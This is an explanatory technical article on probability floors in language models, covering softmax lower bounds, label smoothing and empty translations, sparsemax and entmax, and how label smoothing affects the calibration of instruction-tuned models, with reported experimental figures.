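# Probability floors in language model training and their effect on stated confidence

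## Why a language model gives every word some probability

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Chat assistants produce all their output this way, including any statement of their confidence.

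Language models rarely give any token a probability of exactly zero. After "The capital of France is", even "banana" has a tiny probability. A lower limit on these probabilities is called a probability floor, whether a developer sets it or it follows from the mathematics. Several training methods raise the smallest probabilities by favouring a spread-out distribution, but sampling software often sets them to zero before it draws a token.

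Floors matter because people ask models what is true, and sometimes the right answer is that something cannot happen. A model that gives every token a nonzero probability can still say so, because it can give the word "impossible" a probability close to one. But training that changes token probabilities might also change the certainty a model expresses, and only experiments can settle whether it does.

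### From scores to probabilities

At each step the model computes one raw score per token, the logit. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, write it as a dot product, zᵢ = xᵢ · h + bᵢ. Here the vector h summarises the text so far, xᵢ is a vector that the model has learned for token i, and bᵢ is a constant. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

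pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so softmax gives a token zero probability only if its logit is minus infinity. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits: pᵢ / pⱼ = exp(zᵢ − zⱼ). Each one-point increase in zᵢ − zⱼ multiplies the ratio by about 2.7.

If one token in a vocabulary of 128,000 has a logit 20 higher than every other token's, each of the others gets exp(−20) times its probability, or about 2 in a billion. Together, the other 127,999 tokens get about 0.026% of the probability, and the top token gets the remaining 99.974%.

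Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove a general lower bound in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. If n logits all lie within a range d, every token gets a probability of at least exp(−d)/n. The worst case is a single token at the bottom of the range with all the others at the top. For a range of 20 and 128,000 tokens, the bound is about 1.6 in 100 trillion. This is far below the figure in the example because only one token is at the top there.

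Most models don't limit the range of their logits in advance, but Google's Gemma 2 does. It passes each final logit x through the function 30·tanh(x/30), which keeps every result between −30 and 30, so no two logits can differ by more than 60. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that limit would guarantee each token a probability of at least about 7 × 10⁻³². In the Gemma 2 experiments of *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), the raw logits of the answer labels had a median size of about 42, which the function shrinks to about 27. Developers can also choose a probability floor directly. *Probability Bounding* (2025) proves that for any workable lower and upper limits on the probabilities, clipping the logits to a suitable range before softmax enforces them.

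Softmax does produce exact zeros where engineers build them in. It is also used inside the network to calculate how much weight each token gets when the model processes another token. GPT-style models give every later token a score of minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. Rounding can produce zeros too. The half-precision format float16 has no positive value below about 6 in 100 million, so it would round the example's 2 in a billion to zero.

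Some words have an upper limit on their probability as well as a lower one. Demeter and colleagues prove that if a word's vector lies in the interior of the region that the other vectors span, some other word always has a higher probability, whatever the context. In their smallest model, even the top 500 interior words had an average maximum probability of only 0.004%, compared with 44% for words on the edge. The average for interior words was higher in models whose vectors had more entries, reaching 0.113% in the largest model of the same design and 40% in the largest of another design.

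### What a zero would cost in training

At each position in the training text, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training adjusts the model to lower the average of this loss, which is called the cross-entropy. With natural logarithms, the loss in the example is 0.00026 when the leading token occurs and 20 when any of the others does.

If a language model gives a token probability zero and that token then occurs, the loss on it is infinite. Perplexity, the standard measure of a language model, is the exponential of the average loss, so a single such token makes perplexity infinite for the whole sample, as Martins, Marinho and Martins (2020) point out in *Sparse Text Generation*.

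An n-gram model, an older kind of language model, counts how often each word followed the previous few. Most combinations never appear in its data, so most of its estimates are zero. Engineers therefore added a little probability to every word, which is called smoothing. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) shows how smoothing can harm generated text. An unsmoothed model based on five-word sequences produced locally coherent text, but the smoothed version produced gibberish once it drew a word that had never followed the preceding words in its data. The resulting context was also missing from the data, so the model had only the smoothed probabilities from which to draw the next word.

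Neural networks keep no such counts, but Hewitt and colleagues argue that they end up in a similar place. Developers often train on each text only once, so every step brings new material. A model that cannot tell exactly which words are impossible gets a lower loss by leaving a little probability on all of them. The paper describes the result as a mixture:

P = λP* + (1 − λ)Q

P* is the true distribution of text, Q is nearly uniform, and λ is close to one. With a vocabulary of 128,000 words and λ at least 0.8, the paper's example, a word that never occurs in a given context gets a probability of at most about 1.6 in a million. This is an idealisation, and nobody can observe λ directly.

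Training also never drives a logit to minus infinity, even for a token that never appears. The gradient formula in Martins and colleagues implies that each update lowers an absent token's logit in proportion to the token's current probability. At a probability of 2 in a billion, the reduction is close to zero. Veličković and colleagues mention these shrinking updates, along with errors in the training data, as possible reasons why trained models keep their logits within a modest range. Their measurements come from inside the network, but the gradient argument also applies to the output layer. Some functions do produce exact zeros, such as entmax, which Martins and colleagues use in place of softmax.

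### Small probabilities along a sequence

The probability of a string is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. This product shrinks quickly as the string gets longer. A string of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a probability of about 1 in 38,000.

With a floor of h per token, the probability of a particular string of T tokens can be as low as h to the power T. If h is exp(−20), a five-token string can have a probability of exp(−100), about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025) prove that the minimum can be reached. They construct a model that gives every token of the correct answer exactly the floor probability, though another model with the same floor could give that answer a probability of 99%.

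One analysis of reinforcement learning, in which software rewards a model for correct answers, found that this training can multiply the probability of a correct answer by at most a fixed factor. The factor depends on how far the developer lets the model drift from its starting point. If it is a thousand, a string with probability 10⁻⁴⁴ can rise only to 10⁻⁴¹, so a positive probability can still be effectively zero.

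Rare tokens can together have a substantial chance of appearing in a long text, even though each one is very unlikely. If each step leaves 0.026% for the 127,999 trailing tokens, a text of 1,000 tokens has about a 23% chance of containing at least one of them. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) proves that a text ends with probability one if the probability of the end token stays high enough at every step, and any constant floor meets that condition. With a floor of 2 in a billion, however, it could take nearly 500 million tokens on average for the text to end.

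Some of the probability goes to malformed token sequences. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, always splits a given text the same way, so the training data contain only that split. But other token sequences can spell the same text, and "Hello, world" has hundreds of possible splits. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* that softmax gives every split a positive probability.

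Each of these leaks is tiny, but they add up over a long string. When Vieira and colleagues ruled out all irregular splits and rescaled the rest, the loss of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on newspaper text fell from 161.5 to 160.1 bits per string. By their formula, a drop of 1.4 bits means that only about 38% of the strings the model generates have the regular split throughout. For one passage about the actor Robert Boulter, the older model GPT-2 gave the regular split 2.7% of the passage's probability and gave three irregular splits more. All the splits produce the same text, so a reader would not notice the difference.

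### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Suppose someone asks a model to name the capital of France and state its confidence, and the model answers "Paris" and "95%". Three numbers describe this exchange (the first and last are made up for illustration).

| Quantity | What it refers to | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | the chance that the model's next token would be "Paris" | 55% |
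| Probability that the claim is true | whether Paris is the capital of France | practically 100% |
| Stated confidence | the certainty that the model reports | 95% |

The 55% reflects the choice of wording rather than doubt about geography. The model could also have begun with "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), who give this example in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, group answers with the same meaning and add up their probabilities to get what they call semantic confidence. Here it might be 97%. Semantic confidence still measures only what the model tends to write, so a model that has learned a popular error can repeat it with a semantic confidence of 97%.

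The stated 95% is also text. *ConfTuner* (2025) treats the report as a choice among the tokens 0 to 100, each with its own softmax probability. The model might write "95" with a probability of 40% and "90" with a probability of 30%. For a different question, it might write "0" with a probability of 99%. A floor under token probabilities therefore doesn't prevent a model from stating a confidence of 0%. For example, a model asked whether Rome is the capital of France can report 0% confidence in "yes" even though softmax gives the token "yes" a small positive probability.

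Researchers often use token probabilities to estimate whether an answer is right. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes two standard methods. One multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The other, p(True), shows the model its own answer and measures the probability that it would write "True" as its verdict. Where the probability is measured matters a lot for models that reason before they answer, because the probability of the first token is not the probability of the answer the model eventually reaches (*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, 2026).

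Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show how weakly an answer's probability can be connected to its correctness. They took answers from five open models on four sets of questions and changed only the text in front of each answer. They scored each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which, unlike their product, does not shrink with length. The score averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The answers, their correctness and the stated confidence were the same in both cases, so at least one of those averages must be a poor guide to how often the answers were correct.

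### Entropy, calibration and two scores

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero bits when one token has all the probability, 2 bits for four equally likely tokens and about 17 bits for 128,000 equally likely ones. If one of those 128,000 tokens has a logit 20 points above the others, which are all equal, the entropy is 0.008 bits. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) uses both entropy and token probability as internal signs of a translation model's confidence. Neither measures truth directly. For example, four equally likely ways to phrase one correct answer can give 2 bits of entropy even though the answer itself is not in doubt.

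A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort answers into groups of similar confidence, usually ten, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

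Suppose a model gives ten answers. It assigns 90% confidence to five of them, and four are right. It assigns 60% to the other five, and two are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 20 points, which average to an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.15.

AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, not on the confidence levels themselves. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The ten answers include six right and four wrong, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2. The AUROC is therefore 17/24, or about 0.71, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. If the model had given confidences of 80% and 40% instead of 90% and 60%, its ECE would drop to zero and its AUROC would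 not change.

The two scores can also diverge for real models. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the change of context raised the token score's average AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757 but left its average ECE almost unchanged, at 0.309 and 0.308. The gap in ECE between stated confidence and token probability also varies with the language of the question. On AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice test, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability in African languages, but about equal values in English.

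Nakkiran and colleagues found that models that had only been pretrained on text had well-calibrated semantic confidence when they answered directly. Step-by-step reasoning and reinforcement learning for chat use both disrupted that calibration.

ECE and AUROC are both poor at separating impossible claims from unlikely ones. Suppose a model assesses a thousand impossible claims and gives each a confidence of 0.1%. Its ECE is 0.001, which in practice is indistinguishable from the zero it would get if it gave each claim 0%. AUROC cannot be calculated for this set because it requires some true claims.

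## Label smoothing in translation and the empty output

Softmax keeps every probability above zero, but the smallest ones can be minute. Label smoothing is a training method that pushes them up towards a level the developer chooses. In ordinary training, the target gives the correct token a probability of one and every other token zero. Label smoothing mixes that target with a uniform distribution:

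q′ᵢ = (1 − e)·qᵢ + e/V

Here qᵢ is the original target for token i, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and e is the smoothing rate, often 0.1. Smoothing has the same effect as swapping the correct token, with probability e, for one drawn at random from the whole vocabulary.

*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced label smoothing for a network that sorted pictures into 1,000 classes. Ordinary training sets the correct label's target probability to exactly one, which no finite logits can produce, so training keeps widening the gap between that label's logit and the rest. The paper argued that this could make a network overfit its training examples and become too confident to adapt. Smoothing at a rate of 0.1 lowered the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points.

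Two years later, *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, and trained it to translate with the same smoothing rate. In an English-to-German test, smoothing made the model less sure of each token, which worsened perplexity from 4.67 to 4.92. But it slightly improved BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations, from 25.3 to 25.8. A rate of 0.1 became common in machine translation.

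### The floor that smoothing aims for

With smoothed targets, the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is pᵢ − q′ᵢ, the model's probability minus the smoothed target, so it is zero only when the two are equal. A model that fits its training data perfectly therefore gives the correct token a probability of 1 − e + e/V and every other token e/V.

With e = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 32,000, the correct token gets 90.0003% and each of the others gets about 1 in 320,000. The correct token's logit has to be only 12.6 higher than the rest, which is achievable in a real network. When more than one token could come next, as is often the case, the optimal model multiplies each token's true probability by 0.9 and adds e/V (Liang, Wang and Cao, 2022, *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*).

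Nothing enforces this floor, and Liang and colleagues observed probabilities below it in trained models. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) measured the least likely first token in a German-to-English model. Smoothing raised its probability from about 1 in a trillion to about 2 in 100 million. The theoretical floor for the model's vocabulary of roughly 30,000 tokens was about 3 in a million, over 100 times higher.

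### When the best translation is no translation

Translation software of this period usually searched for the most probable translation instead of drawing tokens at random. There are too many possible translations to check them all, so it used beam search, which keeps only a few of the most probable partial translations at each step.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to identify a translation model's most probable output. Each added token can only lower a translation's probability, so their program could discard any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences with a model that translated into German. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable output was empty, consisting only of the end token.

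Beam search with a width of ten never returned an empty translation, but it missed the most probable output for 57.7% of the sentences. These misses made the system usable, as BLEU was 30.3 with beam search and only 2.1 with exact search, which always finds the most probable output. The problem was worst for long sentences, and the most probable output was empty for almost every sentence over 40 tokens.

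Label smoothing offers a simple explanation. Treat the loss on each token, −ln p, as its cost, measured in units called nats. The output with the lowest total cost is the most probable. For a perfectly fitted model with e = 0.1 and V = 32,000:

- ending at once, when that is wrong, costs −ln(0.1/32,000), or about 12.7 nats;
- each correct token costs at least −ln(0.900003), or about 0.105 nats.

Dividing 12.7 by 0.105 gives about 120, so any translation longer than about 120 tokens is less probable than the empty string, even if the model predicts every token as well as smoothing allows. Liang and colleagues derived this limit and noted that it doesn't depend on the length of the source sentence. Real models assign much lower probabilities to each token. At an average token probability of 0.65 (the geometric mean), each token adds 0.43 nats to the translation's negative log probability, so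 a translation of only 30 tokens is already less probable than the empty string.

### How far smoothing was responsible

Shi and colleagues tested this explanation by training translation models with and without smoothing. They translated 200 sentences in each direction, using a beam width of 512 to find more of the highly probable outputs.

| Direction | Empty outputs, no smoothing | Empty outputs, smoothing of 0.1 |
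|---|---|---|
| German to English | 43.0% | 52.5% |
| English to German | 42.5% | 52.5% |
| Japanese to Chinese | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Chinese to Japanese | 0.5% | 1.0% |

The share rose in all four directions, though by only one or two sentences for Japanese and Chinese. Between German and English, most of the problem already existed without smoothing.

In the German-to-English model, label smoothing made the empty string more probable than a 20-token translation, mainly by making correct tokens less probable. It raised their average negative log-probability from 0.40 to 0.51 nats, and so raised the total for a 20-token translation from about 8.0 to 10.2 nats. The empty string's total rose less, from 8.9 to 9.4 nats, because smoothing only slightly lowered the probability of ending at once, from about 1.3 to 0.8 in 10,000. Both probabilities are far above the theoretical floor, so the floor was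 not the main mechanism here either.

Shi and colleagues traced the rest of the problem to the end token. Every training sentence ends with the same token, whatever its length, so the model has a single vector for it. The model has to make that token almost certain at the right position and almost impossible everywhere else, and the token still gets some probability at the first position. When they gave each sentence length its own end token, the share of empty German-to-English outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. They also exempted the new tokens from label smoothing, but that change alone can't explain the drop, because the unsmoothed model with a single end token still produced empty outputs 43% of the time.

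Unpredictable target lengths made the spillover worse. In a separate test without smoothing, Shi and colleagues removed English–German training pairs whose target length was unusual for the source length. Keeping only the most frequent 75% of target lengths cut empty outputs from 42.5% to 20%, and keeping only 50% cut them to 1%.

*Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (Peters and Martins, 2021) reports a larger effect of smoothing than Shi and colleagues did. It counted how often the empty string was more probable than the translation that beam search found. Across six translation directions, this happened 4% to 23% of the time without smoothing and 22% to 54% of the time with a smoothing rate of 0.1. By that count, smoothing accounted for about a third of such cases in the Japanese-to-English model and about nine tenths in the English-to-Romanian one. The training sets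 were much smaller than those of Shi and colleagues, which may partly explain the difference.

Liang and colleagues tried to undo smoothing after training. They subtracted a constant from every token probability, set negative results to zero and rescaled the rest. For English to German with a beam width of 200, BLEU was 38.2 without smoothing and 37.2 with it. Subtracting e/V raised the smoothed model's score to 38.0. Subtracting a thousand times as much raised it to 39.3, which suggests that much of the misplaced probability had sources other than smoothing. They called smoothing "partially responsible" for the empty outputs.

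Even a perfect model can assign the highest probability to an empty output. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, each with a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If one training example in a trillion is bad, and the bad examples are split among ten outputs, each of those outputs is far more probable than any single good abstract. A model that learned these frequencies exactly would rank a bad output first, although it would almost never produce one when sampling. For a simple sentence with only 20 good translations, bad outputs would need to make up a third of the data for this to happen.

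Yoshida and colleagues also found that general-purpose language models often rank an empty response as the most probable. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model did so for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. For Alpaca and Guanaco, versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. The prompts for which LLaMA ranked a non-empty response highest were mostly factual questions with one answer.

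A small probability on the empty output can be reasonable. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) describes a bet that risks $1,000 to win $1 if a test set contains no empty translations. Few people would take it, because real data contain errors such as a German clause paired with the single English word "And". The fault in these systems was that they ranked whole outputs by probability, even though the probability of good translations was spread across many alternatives.

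### Better calibrated tokens, underconfident sentences

Smoothing also changed how well probabilities matched accuracy, and the effect depended on the unit measured. For individual tokens, Peters and Martins found that a rate of 0.1 lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) in all six translation directions, for example from 0.146 to 0.078 for German to English. ECE here uses only the most probable token at each step, so it can fall even when the many unlikely tokens gain probability they should not have.

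Liang and colleagues found that a model trained with label smoothing was underconfident about whole sentences. They added up the probabilities of the 200 best English-to-German outputs from beam search and checked how often the human translation was among them. The smoothed model gave the 200 outputs a combined probability of 3.1%, but they included the human translation 13.6% of the time. Without smoothing, the combined probability was 9.7%. Small reductions in token probability compound over a sentence. If each token's probability falls by a tenth, a 20-token sentence keeps only 12% of its original probability.

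These are all token probabilities or products of them. The translation models did not state any confidence, so the results cannot show what smoothing does to a chat model's reported certainty.

### Sparsemax and entmax

Another remedy was to let the model give bad tokens a probability of exactly zero. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed a replacement for softmax that does this. Sparsemax chooses the probability distribution closest to the logits in ordinary straight-line distance. To calculate it, software subtracts a threshold τ from every logit and turns negative results into zeros:

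pᵢ = max(zᵢ − τ, 0)

The threshold is whatever value makes the probabilities sum to one. Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, extended the idea to a family of functions called entmax:

pᵢ = max((α − 1)zᵢ − τ, 0)^(1/(α − 1))

Setting α to 2 gives sparsemax, and as α approaches 1 the function becomes softmax. Every value above 1 can produce exact zeros. For three tokens with logits of 2, 1.5 and 0, the results are:

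| Function | Logit 2 | Logit 1.5 | Logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 57.4% | 34.8% | 7.8% |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 67.4% | 32.6% | 0% |
| Sparsemax | 75% | 25% | 0% |

Peters and colleagues trained one such model to inflect words. For the past participle of "draw", it gave a positive probability to only three strings: "drawed" (66.4%), the correct "drawn" (32.2%) and "draw" (1.4%).

If the end token has zero probability at the first step, the empty string also has zero probability, so it cannot be more probable than any other translation. In *Speeding Up Entmax*, Tezekbayev, Nikoulina and colleagues (2021) measured how often the empty string was more probable than the beam search translation on development examples, which researchers set aside to check a model while they are building it.

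| Function | German to English | English to German | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 7.5% | 29.8% | 31.7% |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Sparsemax | 0% | 0.03% | 0% |

Entmax at α = 1.5 did not reduce translation quality. Its BLEU scores in the three translation directions were 36.6, 28.6 and 23.9, compared with 35.3, 28.7 and 22.4 for softmax. Sparsemax did worse than softmax in the last two.

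Adding label smoothing could bring the problem back. In Peters and Martins's experiments with unsmoothed entmax, the empty string scored higher than the model's translation less than 1% of the time in every translation direction. With a smoothing rate of 0.1, the share stayed below 1% between German and English but reached 44% for English to Romanian. In some other directions, it varied widely between training runs.

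### What exact zeros cost

When sparsemax gives the correct token zero probability, the standard loss is infinite. A small change in that token's logit also usually leaves its probability at zero, so a loss that depends only on the probabilities provides no gradient to raise the logit.

Martins and Astudillo solved both problems with a special loss. Its gradient for each logit is the token's probability minus its target, as with softmax and the standard loss. A correct token with zero probability therefore gets a gradient of −1, which raises its logit as strongly as possible. Entmax has a matching loss with the same property. A token wrongly set to zero can recover, but only if it appears as the correct token in the training data. It can't recover when a model trains only on its own output, because the model never generates a token with zero probability.

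The usual form of label smoothing adds an infinite penalty for any zero probability, so Peters and Martins had to derive a new version for entmax. Martins and colleagues proposed a version of perplexity that stays finite by first adding a small constant to every probability, which restores a floor for measurement.

Producing exact zeros also took more computing time. Entmax has to find its threshold at every step, usually by sorting the logits. Tezekbayev and colleagues found that softmax translated almost twice as fast as entmax with full sorting. They matched softmax's speed by fixing the threshold in advance, but the outputs no longer summed to exactly one.

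Softmax training is guaranteed to recover the true probabilities, but *Is Softmax Loss All You Need?* (2026) points out that this guarantee does not carry over directly to sparsemax and entmax. Their losses preserve the ranking of the options but put less weight on reproducing small positive probabilities, so a model trained with them may give a rare continuation zero probability, as if it were impossible.

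None of these papers tested why large language models kept softmax, but their results suggest some reasons. Softmax works with the standard loss, which is hard to beat for training from scratch. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) compared that loss with two alternatives that stay finite at zero probability. The standard loss learned fastest and gave the best results on two translation datasets and one summarisation dataset, although the training settings had been chosen for it.

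The empty output is also no longer much of a practical problem. Chat software usually samples tokens instead of searching for the most probable complete response, so an empty response with a tiny probability rarely appears. Developers who want exact zero probabilities can apply a cut-off after training without changing the model.

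## Label smoothing when a chat model is fine-tuned

Label smoothing was common in machine translation, but few developers use it when they turn a language model into a chat assistant by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. In instruction tuning, they train the model on instructions and good responses to them, usually without smoothing the targets.

Fine-tuning often makes a model too sure of its answers. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) used MMLU, a large set of four-option questions on academic and professional subjects, to compare open models with and without instruction tuning. The tuned versions were overconfident, even though their developers had tuned them on different data. Huang and colleagues then tested whether label smoothing could prevent this.

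### Eighteen fine-tuned models

The researchers started with Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, none of which had been instruction-tuned. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. They tuned each model on three public instruction datasets (Alpaca, Tulu 3 and OpenHermes), once without label smoothing and once with a smoothing rate of 0.1.

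Besides MMLU, Huang and colleagues used HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a short description, and ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Five solved examples came before each question. They measured confidence as the probability that a model gave to its chosen answer, and the models did not state any confidence themselves.

On MMLU, smoothing lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) in all nine cases:

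| Tuning data | Model | Accuracy, no smoothing | Accuracy, smoothing | ECE, no smoothing | ECE, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Mistral 7B | 57.9% | 59.0% | 0.134 | 0.094 |
| Alpaca | Llama 3 8B | 63.8% | 63.6% | 0.113 | 0.073 |
| Alpaca | Gemma 2 2B | 52.8% | 53.2% | 0.343 | 0.125 |
| Tulu 3 | Mistral 7B | 60.0% | 60.3% | 0.096 | 0.028 |
| Tulu 3 | Llama 3 8B | 65.1% | 64.6% | 0.050 | 0.012 |
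| Tulu 3 | Gemma 2 2B | 53.3% | 53.1% | 0.341 | 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | Mistral 7B | 60.2% | 60.2% | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| OpenHermes | Llama 3 8B | 65.4% | 64.6% | 0.038 | 0.016 |
| OpenHermes | Gemma 2 2B | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.353 | 0.016 |

Calibration changed most in Gemma 2 2B fine-tuned on OpenHermes. Without label smoothing, the model answered 54.1% of the questions correctly and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.353. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 89%. With smoothing, its average confidence was within 1.6 percentage points of its accuracy.

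ECE also fell in every comparison on HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, and accuracy never changed by more than about one percentage point on any of the three tests. The paper lists identical HellaSwag figures for Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B after fine-tuning on Alpaca, which looks like a copying error. Some HellaSwag scores are also too close to chance to show much knowledge. After fine-tuning on Tulu 3 with smoothing, Gemma 2 2B got 27.1% right, when guessing would get 25%. Its low ECE of 0.041 mainly shows that it assigned suitably low probabilities to its guesses.

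A follow-up shows how well calibrated the models were before tuning. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, used GlobalMMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages. These are the average ECEs before and after tuning on OpenHermes:

| Model | Before tuning | Tuned, no smoothing | Tuned, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
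| Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 |

Smoothing mostly preserved the calibration the models already had. It worked even for Yoruba, which was missing from the tuning data. Ordinary tuning had raised the model's confidence in its Yoruba answers without making them more accurate.

The results were less clear on MMLU-ProX, a harder test with up to ten options per question. Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.143 before tuning, 0.159 after ordinary tuning on OpenHermes and 0.153 with smoothing. Mistral 7B's ECE improved from 0.150 to 0.132 after tuning without smoothing, so instruction tuning does not always harm calibration.

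Memory is one practical obstacle to smoothing. The ordinary loss requires the correct token's logit and a running total over the vocabulary, which software can calculate in pieces. Smoothing also requires the average of all the logits, which the most memory-efficient programs did not support. The standard method used 28,000 megabytes for 8,192 tokens and Gemma 2 2B's vocabulary of 256,000. Huang and colleagues wrote a program that did the same calculation in less time, using 1,164 megabytes.

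### What drives the overconfidence

With unsmoothed targets, training keeps raising the correct token's probability even after the model has learned the answer. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* that this matters most for facts the model already knew.

They sorted training questions by asking Llama 3 8B each one many times. A question counted as known if the model's top answer was right with each of ten different prompts, and as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of each kind. With known questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 training steps but confidence kept rising, until even wrong answers had an average confidence above 85%. With unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. The model also became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.85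 compared with 0.77 for known questions.

When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of the known questions, calibration improved on one test and worsened on another. They instead kept all the questions and applied smoothing only to those where the model's loss was already low. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, ECE fell from 0.165 to 0.048 and accuracy stayed at about 81%.

The benefit was smaller on unfamiliar material. After tuning on elementary science questions, the model had an ECE of 0.234 on MMLU's psychology questions without smoothing and 0.148 with selective smoothing, which is still a large error.

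When Wang and colleagues smoothed every example, accuracy fell, which seems to conflict with the results of Huang and colleagues. The training data may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues used narrow question sets, some with about a thousand examples or fewer, and tested the models on closely related questions. Smoothing may have weakened the effect of the few examples there that taught the model something new. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

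### A lower bound on entropy

When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models with 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters on the same data, label smoothing clearly improved calibration in the largest model but helped the other two much less. They attribute the difference to a limit on how sharply the last layer can concentrate probability.

The last layer calculates each logit from h, a vector that summarises the text so far and has D entries, where D is the hidden size. Suppose no entry of h is larger than σₕ in absolute value, and the matrix of token vectors can stretch a vector by at most a factor of σ_C. Then the square root of the sum of the squared logits is at most ρ√D, where ρ = σ_C · σₕ.

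For logits of a given length, entropy is lowest when one token has a high logit and all the others share the same slightly negative one. The greatest possible gap g between them is almost exactly ρ√D when the vocabulary is large. With V tokens in the vocabulary, the lowest possible entropy, in nats, is:

H_min = ln(1 + (V − 1)e⁻ᵍ) + g(V − 1)e⁻ᵍ / (1 + (V − 1)e⁻ᵍ)

When g is large, doubling the vocabulary roughly doubles this minimum. A larger hidden size lowers the minimum very quickly because g is inside an exponential.

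The three Llama models have the same vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens but different hidden sizes. The table shows what the formula would imply if ρ were 0.3125 in all of them, a value chosen here to give the largest model a gap of 20:

| Llama model | Hidden size | Greatest gap | Lowest entropy | Highest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4,096 | 20 | 0.008 bits | 99.97% |
| 3 billion | 3,072 | 17.3 | 0.10 bits | 99.6% |
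| 1 billion | 2,048 | 14.1 | 1.85 bits | 91.5% |

Under this assumption, the smallest model could never give a token a probability above 91.5%. Smoothing at a rate of 0.1 sets a target probability of 90%, so the model would have almost no excess confidence to remove.

The theorem is sound, but it may not explain the experiment. Training determines the token vectors and can make them longer in a small model, so the architecture does not determine ρ. Huang and colleagues do not report ρ for the models they tuned.

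The bound also applies to the whole vocabulary, whereas the calibration tests cover only a few answer options. In the multilingual follow-up, Huang and colleagues rescaled the options' probabilities to sum to one. A gap of 14.1 allows one option to be more than a million times as probable as another. After rescaling, the model could therefore be over 99.999% confident in one of four options, even though that option's token could have at most 91.5% of the probability across the full vocabulary.

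The findings of Wang and colleagues suggest another explanation. Overconfidence came from training examples that covered facts the model had already learned, and small models have fewer such examples because they have learned fewer facts. However, Wang and colleagues did not test models this small.

### Whether capping logits makes small models more confident

Gemma 2 2B is a problem for the entropy explanation. It has a hidden size of only 2,304 and a vocabulary twice as large as Llama's. With the same ρ as in the table, its lowest entropy would be about 1.7 bits, close to that of the smallest Llama. Yet it was by far the most overconfident model on MMLU, and smoothing helped it most.

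Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to a cap on the model's final logits, which they argue lowers the bound on entropy and so lets small models become overconfident. According to the developers' report, *Gemma 2* (2024), the cap keeps these logits between −30 and 30.

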